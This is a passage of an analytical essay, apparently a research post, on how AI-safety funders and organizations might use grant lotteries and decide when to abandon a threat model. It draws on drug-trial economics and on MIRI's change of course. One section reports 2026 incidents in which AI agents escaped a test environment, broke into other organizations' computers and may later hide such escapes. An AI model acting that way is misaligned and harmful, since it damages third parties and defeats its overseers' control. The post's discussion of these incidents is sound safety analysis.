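All the scientists in Avin's model follow the same simple rule, so his criticism of peer review doesn't depend on the disputed claim that scientists should deliberately seek novelty. But the model assumes that scientists are equally able, and a community in it gains by moving to new areas. It also leaves out a funder who deliberately looks for gaps, so it can't show that a lottery would do better than such a funder. Avin warns against basing policy on a single idealized model.

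Several funders have used lotteries to award real research grants. *Mavericks and Lotteries* names New Zealand's Health Research Council, which started its Explorer Grants in 2013, and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, which added a lottery to its "Experiment!" program in 2017. Both wanted to encourage novel ideas.

The German program allows a direct comparison of a lottery with expert judgment. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* explains that in each round a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals, and the foundation then drew the same number by lot from all the eligible ones. In both groups, 60 percent of the projects led to publications, so the jury may have been no better than chance at picking successful projects from the eligible proposals. But the groups were small, and publication rates don't measure how important the publications were.

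Austria's 1000 Ideas program provides more evidence about the ideas themselves. It gives researchers €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Experts first decide which anonymous proposals are good enough, and a lottery helps make the final choice. The consulting firm Technopolis evaluated the program for the Austrian Science Fund, which runs it. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports that applicants' past citations mattered less than in the fund's ordinary grants, while novelty and links between disciplines mattered more. The results also varied more, as expected from riskier projects, and about a quarter of recipients said they had missed their original goals. The lottery may not explain all of this, because the program also differs from ordinary grants in other ways, including its anonymous applications and openness to failure.

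A lottery can also change who applies. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began using one for small grants in 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70 percent. Awards went to a somewhat wider range of people and universities, but the academy didn't report whether the recipients' ideas were more varied.

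For AI safety, the applicant pool could be a serious limitation, as it was for Refine. If 90 of the 100 proposals that pass review are about misalignment, a lottery for ten grants will give nine of them to misalignment on average, and all ten about a third of the time. A funder could hold a separate draw for other dangers, but would first have to decide which dangers deserve one.

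## When an organization should give up its threat model

The portfolio argument depends on organizations persisting with unpopular threat models, but its fifth premise also requires them to give up a threat model once the evidence counts against it.

### Working on a threat model without believing it

In the example with three rival threat models, the second founder builds an organization around B but gives it a probability of only 0.3. The staff can plan their work as if B were true, since they can't design precautions against a danger while also planning for its absence. But if someone asks them how likely B is, they should answer 0.3.

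Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, warned against a similar habit in a 2022 essay on dying with dignity. By then he thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment. He imagined a reader with a clever plan that works only if some unlikely assumption is true. The reader reasons that since everyone will die if the assumption is false, they might as well act as if it were true.

Yudkowsky replied that people who reason this way rarely stop at one assumption. They assume away the next unwelcome fact too, and soon they are planning for a world nothing like the real one. He thought an argument of this kind could justify at most one such gamble, and that people usually don't count how many they have made. He added that these schemes are often harmful and draw people away from work that might help in the real world.

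In the worked example, a plan's value falls quickly as it depends on more assumptions. An organization with eight productive people on B raises the field's chance of success by 0.165. If its plan also depends on AI companies agreeing to share their records, and there is a 50% chance that they will, the plan adds only 0.083. This is still more than the 0.067 the organization could add by moving to A. If the plan also depends on governments acting on the results, with another independent 50% chance, it adds 0.041, and the organization should find a better plan or move.

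Yudkowsky's warning doesn't apply to a specialist merely because its threat model is probably wrong. The specialist on B relies on other organizations to work on A and would be alarmed if they stopped, so it isn't assuming that A is false. Yudkowsky also didn't object to long shots in themselves. He was glad that MIRI had tried to solve alignment, because nobody could have known beforehand that a serious attempt wouldn't be enough.

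The warning does apply when an organization picks a threat model because it is convenient. A group that only knows how to test language models has a reason to hope that dangerous AI will resemble them. It also applies when acting on a false threat model would do harm. If a group wrongly assumes that people can contain the first dangerous AIs, its research may be merely useless, but telling a company it can safely release a model could be disastrous.

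Ladish replied to Yudkowsky in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recommending that people think like a player who is losing a game and keeps watching for an unlikely way to win, without pretending that it is likely. He admitted that this could tempt people to plan around "comfortable improbabilities", which he urged them not to do.

### How far the credence can fall

Suppose two organizations specialize in A and a third in B, and the evidence starts to count against B. As the credence in B falls to q, the credences in A and C rise but keep their ratio of 6 to 1, so the credence in A is (6/7)(1 − q).

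By staying on B, the third organization's eight productive people add

q × (1 − e^(−0.8)) = 0.551q

to the field's chance of success. If they moved to A, where sixteen people already work productively, they would add

(6/7)(1 − q) × (e^(−1.6) − e^(−2.4)) = 0.095(1 − q).

Staying on B and moving to A add the same amount when q is about 0.15, and moving to C would add slightly less than moving to A. So the organization should stay on B until its credence has fallen from 0.3 to about half that. If it stays well past that point even though moving would be easy, it is staying out of inertia.

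Leaving a threat model too early can reduce the field's chance of success about as much as leaving too late. An organization that moves to A when its credence in B is still 0.25 lowers that chance by 0.066, and one that is still working on B when its credence has fallen to 0.05 lowers it by 0.063.

The stopping point depends heavily on what else is happening in the field.

| Situation | Credence in B at which to leave |
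|---|---|
| Two other organizations on A, none on B, and moving is free | 0.15 |
| Moving uses up a quarter of the time left | 0.12 |
| Moving uses up half of the time left | 0.09 |
| Another organization arrives on B | 0.28 |
| One of the organizations on A closes | 0.28 |
| A and B are independent joint threats | 0.12 |

The time it takes to switch lowers the threshold because people who are retraining don't reduce any danger. If moving to A takes half of the time left before the catastrophe would happen, the organization's eight people will do only as much work on A as four who were already working on it. The threshold should be lower still if the evidence is likely to shift back, since the organization might have to move twice.

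A second organization starting work on B has the opposite effect, because the work on B would continue without the first. If the credence in B then falls to 0.25, one of the two should move to A. They need to agree on which one, because if both leave, nobody will be working on B. Once one has moved, the other should stay until the credence falls to about 0.125 and then move to C, because A is so crowded by then.

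With joint threats, evidence against B doesn't make A more likely. In the last row of the table, A's probability of causing a catastrophe stays at 0.6, and the organization working on B should give it up only when B's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.12.

These thresholds assume that the organization's people would move to another threat model. If they would instead leave AI safety, the field would lose their work on B and gain nothing on A. Closing might still be right, because their donors could spend the money elsewhere, but the credence would have to fall further.

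### Drug companies with only one drug

Drug companies make a similar decision, and researchers can check how it turned out. After a phase 1 safety trial, a company either pays for a larger phase 2 trial or abandons the drug. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compares how established and young companies made this decision for 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. The established companies typically had many drugs in development, while the young ones had none on the market and often only one in trials.

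| Type of company | Drugs in phase 1 | Reached phase 2 within two years | Of those, reached phase 3 within three more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 139 | 45% | 35% |
| Young | 96 | 61% | 14% |
| Young, with less than $30 million in cash | 55 | 51% | 25% |
| Young, with more cash | 41 | 76% | 3% |

Young companies were more likely to continue after phase 1, but their drugs did worse afterwards. In phase 2, tumors shrank in about 6 percent of their patients, compared with 12 percent for established companies. Of the drugs that reached phase 2 within two years, regulators eventually approved 8.5 percent of the young companies' drugs and 28.6 percent of the established companies' drugs.

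Guedj and Scharfstein think managers are reluctant to abandon their company's only drug. Suppose the next trial costs I and succeeds with probability p. Success would be worth X to the company, and the drug is worth L if the company stops now. The company should continue when pX − I is at least L. But if it stops, managers may lose their jobs or the value of skills that are useful only for that drug, so they continue when pX − I + b is at least L, where b is what continuing is worth to them personally. In an established company, senior managers choose among many drugs and have no special reason to protect any one of them.

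Suppose that b is 0.05 in the worked example, so that staying on B is worth as much to an organization's leaders as a 0.05 increase in the field's chance of success. They will then leave only when their credence falls to 0.07. A switching cost also lowers the threshold, but it is a loss to the whole field, whereas b matters only to the leaders. An outsider who sees an organization persist at a credence of 0.10 can't easily tell whether the reason is b or a switching cost.

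Gambling on more original drugs with larger markets does not seem to explain why young companies continue. Guedj and Scharfstein found little difference in originality, and their result held when they accounted for both originality and market size. Young companies' drugs earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year on the market, compared with $99.7 million for established companies' drugs, though the average for young companies is based on only seven drugs. Having a larger company as a partner made very little difference to whether a young company continued.

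If their explanation is right, large companies may do better in phase 2 simply because they abandon weak drugs before it starts. That would weaken the evidence for Danzon and colleagues' suggestion that companies learn to run trials better as they develop more drugs.

The comparison has weaknesses. Guedj and Scharfstein classified companies by revenue, counting those with $30 million or less as young, rather than by how many drugs they were developing. The young companies were also poorer and less experienced, which could explain some of the difference. Nobody measured the managers' motives, so b could represent honest overconfidence. Companies also choose which drugs to test partly on commercial grounds, so success rates reflect those choices as well as how well the companies develop drugs. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a later comparison of more than 3,000 drug projects, allows for this.

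Worse drugs alone wouldn't explain the pattern, however, because a company with a weaker drug has more reason to stop after phase 1. The results for young companies with plenty of cash are the most worrying for AI safety donors. These companies continued most often, and only one of the 31 drugs they took to phase 2 reached phase 3 in time. A large reserve can keep an unpopular organization running after it loses donors, but it can also let a failing organization continue.

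Scientists who found their own company keep control of later discoveries, which gives them a strong incentive to make them, so Guedj and Scharfstein don't conclude that all research belongs in large companies. A field may therefore want specialists to explore a threat model and someone else to help decide when they should stop.

### Why specialists may be slow to stop

Founders usually begin with a higher credence in their threat model than other people have, since few would start an organization around a danger they considered unlikely. Suppose the founders of the organization on B put its probability at 0.6 when everyone else puts it at 0.3. New evidence lowers everyone else's credence to 0.14, just below the threshold. If the founders give this evidence the same weight, their own credence falls to 0.36, and by their own calculation they should keep working on B. Others in the field would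 still prefer that they switch to another threat model, even though the founders are being honest and rational.

Staff who already accepted an organization's premises when they were hired are unlikely to correct it. They may also lack the skills that a new direction requires. When MIRI changed its priorities in 2024, a commenter on its announcement worried that people it had recruited for technical knowledge, and for optimism about solving alignment, would struggle with policy and public outreach. Moving to a different threat model would probably be harder, because staff would have to change their beliefs as well as the work they do.

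Funding adds to the problem when donors support an organization because they share its leaders' fear. If the leaders announce that their credence has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, some donors may leave, even though the leaders are still right to stay on B. Leaders who expect this have a reason to keep quiet about small changes, but the threshold only works if someone admits how close the organization is to it.

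### Organizations that changed course

MIRI made a large change in 2024. It expected policy and communications to matter more than research from then on, and it saw communications mainly as support for its policy goals. By the time of its 2025 fundraiser, it had about seven full-time people in communications and planned to hire more. Its technical work now supports the same policy goals. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has recently studied whether covert training across several sites could undermine an international pause, and how to stop information leaking out of data centers that inspectors don't trust. *Announcing* (2026), MIRI's mid-year newsletter, lists six more papers from the team.

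MIRI (2026) restated the same threat model in May. It also admits that its earlier efforts failed to prevent what it calls the current emergency. That failure was a good reason to give up on solving the technical problem in time, but not to doubt that the problem is dangerous.

MIRI has shown that it can abandon a method, but that doesn't satisfy the fifth premise. Its staff also believe they are working on the most likely threat model, so they would have to change their minds a great deal before they reached the worked example's threshold for leaving.

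The new method may address more threat models than the old one did. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites misuse and geopolitical instability as well as misaligned AI. People who doubt MIRI's account of misalignment could therefore still support a halt, and MIRI's work might remain useful even if that account were wrong.

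The change also affected MIRI's researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. According to a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a network that applied for grants on behalf of several former MIRI members received relatively little, and the subject still had no new institution. An organization that leaves a threat model could create a similar gap, so it should warn funders and groups doing similar work before it leaves.

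Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its method in 2025. Interpretability researchers had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, argued for a more practical approach. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes this approach as using simpler tools on specific safety problems, such as finding a model's hidden goals, and testing the tools on smaller tasks that stand in for the real problem. It estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

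This was again a change of research agenda, since hidden goals are a misalignment problem under both approaches. The listing also includes a paper that proposes interpretability as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, so the same skills may apply to a different threat model. Smaller tasks also give researchers frequent chances to find out that a tool doesn't work, which makes it easier to give up the tool. But the tool's failure may not show whether the danger is real.

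A closure does not by itself show that an organization gave up its threat model. Shallow Review's *Methodology* says that the reviewers moved agendas they knew to be inactive into a section called the "Graveyard". They put agendas with no public results that year in a separate list, usually after checking with the people involved. These lists cover agendas rather than organizations, and the reviewers redraw the categories every year. An agenda can disappear because its funding ended, its leader took another job or the reviewers merged it with another, even if nobody doubted the threat model.

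The 2025 list of about 70 technical safety organizations includes three closures, all in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute, an alignment group at New York University, and MIRI's technical research. MIRI also appears as an advocacy group on the list of non-technical organizations, so its closure was a change of method. The list does not include reasons for the other two. Conjecture ended Refine without giving up its threat model.

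None of these cases shows an organization dropping a threat model because of evidence against it. MIRI's early turn from speeding up AI to studying its dangers comes closest, but its founders were adopting a threat model for the first time. There may be unpublicized cases, since organizations have little reason to announce that their central assumption was wrong. Still, the fifth premise has less direct support than the portfolio argument needs.

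### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their AI agents had acted without authorization, in some cases breaking into other organizations' computers. These disclosures ought to bear on several threat models, so they were a chance to see whether safety organizations would revise theirs.

Most of the early reactions fitted what people already believed. *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, published by Common Dreams, collected several after the first disclosure. OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which the agents had broken into, said the incident proved his company's long-held view that AI safety requires openness and collaboration. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute rejected the idea that the agents were out of control. She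 argued that they had been pursuing a task people gave them, and that the fault lay in how the developers had rewarded them.

In *AI #178*, Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of presenting the event as a problem of weak safeguards when, in his view, the real problem was severe misalignment of the type that writers on the forum LessWrong had feared for years. He and Khlaaf agree on much of what happened, including that the agents were trying to complete a task. They disagree about whether an agent that ignores its makers' obvious wishes in order to score well is a faulty product or an early version of something much worse, and another incident of the same kind wouldn't settle the question.

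Some individuals did change their minds publicly. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 471* that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". He was particularly disturbed by how the agents communicated and by what looked like selflessness among them. Paul Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and safely. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. His reasons may have gone well beyond the incidents.

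Other warnings that autumn were less new than they seemed. Evan Hubinger, who leads a large alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that leading figures in AI had expressed similar views for years.

No organization seems to have publicly dropped or replaced its threat model in response. The discussion moved to what should happen next. Platformer reported a debate over whether lawmakers should find ways to control the pace of AI development, and MIRI used the incidents and the calls for a slowdown to argue its existing case.

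This could be inertia or the right response. Suppose A is misalignment, B is misuse, and the incidents were twice as likely if A is the correct threat model as if B is. A then goes from being twice as likely as B to four times as likely. In the worked example, the organization on B should leave only when A is about five times as likely, so it should stay. The case for staying is stronger if the two are joint threats. An agent that can break into a company's computers by itself could also help a criminal do so. OpenAI had also deliberately made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test.

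The incidents are more useful for comparing accounts of misalignment, though they don't clearly favor one. Hugging Face detected and contained the agent that broke in, which is encouraging for researchers who work on AI control, but the agents had first escaped the closed environment OpenAI built for the test. Mowshowitz thought developers were catching the severe cases only because AIs weren't yet trying hard to hide. If later agents are just as capable of escaping but start to conceal it, organizations that rely on containment should lower their credence considerably.

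### Telling commitment from inertia

The clearest sign of a reasoned commitment is a stopping condition that an organization states in advance. The organization should specify what result would count against the threat model, how strongly it would count, and what the organization would do in response.

Suppose the organization on B studies misuse, and each year it runs a trial of whether AI gives amateurs significant help with pathogens. If B is correct, the trial has a 50 percent chance of finding such help. If B is wrong, the chance is 20 percent. One trial that finds no help lowers the credence in B from 0.3 to 0.21, and a second lowers it to 0.14. The organization could announce in advance that it will give up B after two such trials in a row, provided that the second doesn't repeat any flaw in the first. If it chose the rule only after seeing the results, it could much more easily find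 an excuse to run a third trial.

An organization's reported credence should also fall sometimes. In this example, the first trial has a 71 percent chance of finding no help, which would lower the credence, while a positive result would raise it to 0.52. The average of the two possible credences, weighted by how likely each is, equals the starting credence of 0.3. Nobody can reasonably expect evidence to make them more confident on average. So if an organization announces year after year that events have confirmed its fears, it is either very lucky or ignoring contrary results.

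Reviewing old predictions helps for the same reason. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) promise to consider how the book has aged. Such a review is most convincing when the authors said beforehand what would count as a mistake and someone who disagrees with them helps judge it.

Conditions are harder to write for a threat model like MIRI's. If someone builds a superhuman AI and no catastrophe follows, that would be powerful evidence against the threat model, but it would come too late to help much with planning. Such an organization can still set conditions on the earlier steps in its account. For instance, it could say which ways of building AI would make the catastrophe it fears less likely, or which findings about how AI models acquire goals would surprise it. It can also set a date for reviewing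 the whole threat model with outsiders.

Organizations may resist being so specific. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI representative said it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before, so its record was little help in judging them, except to show that it could succeed at something new. That is a fair reason not to promise results, but an organization in this position can still say which results would make it stop, and this is more necessary for a new kind of project than for a familiar one.

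Another good sign is that an organization keeps track of who else works on its threat model. Leaders who have thought about their place in the field should be able to say whether they would switch to a different threat model if another competent group started working on theirs. If they welcome the newcomer but can't imagine what they would do differently, they probably care more about the organization than about its contribution.

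Donors can play the role of senior managers in a large drug company, because a donor who funds several threat models has less reason to protect any one of them. They could pay in stages and ask before each payment whether the stopping condition has been met. Guedj and Scharfstein point out that venture capital firms already pay in stages, but this may not be enough, since a firm that hopes to sell its shares soon may want even a poor drug to advance. An AI safety donor known for discovering a cause might be equally reluctant to abandon it. Donors could also promise to pay for a year of retraining if an organization concludes that its threat model is wrong, so its leaders and staff would have less to lose by saying so.
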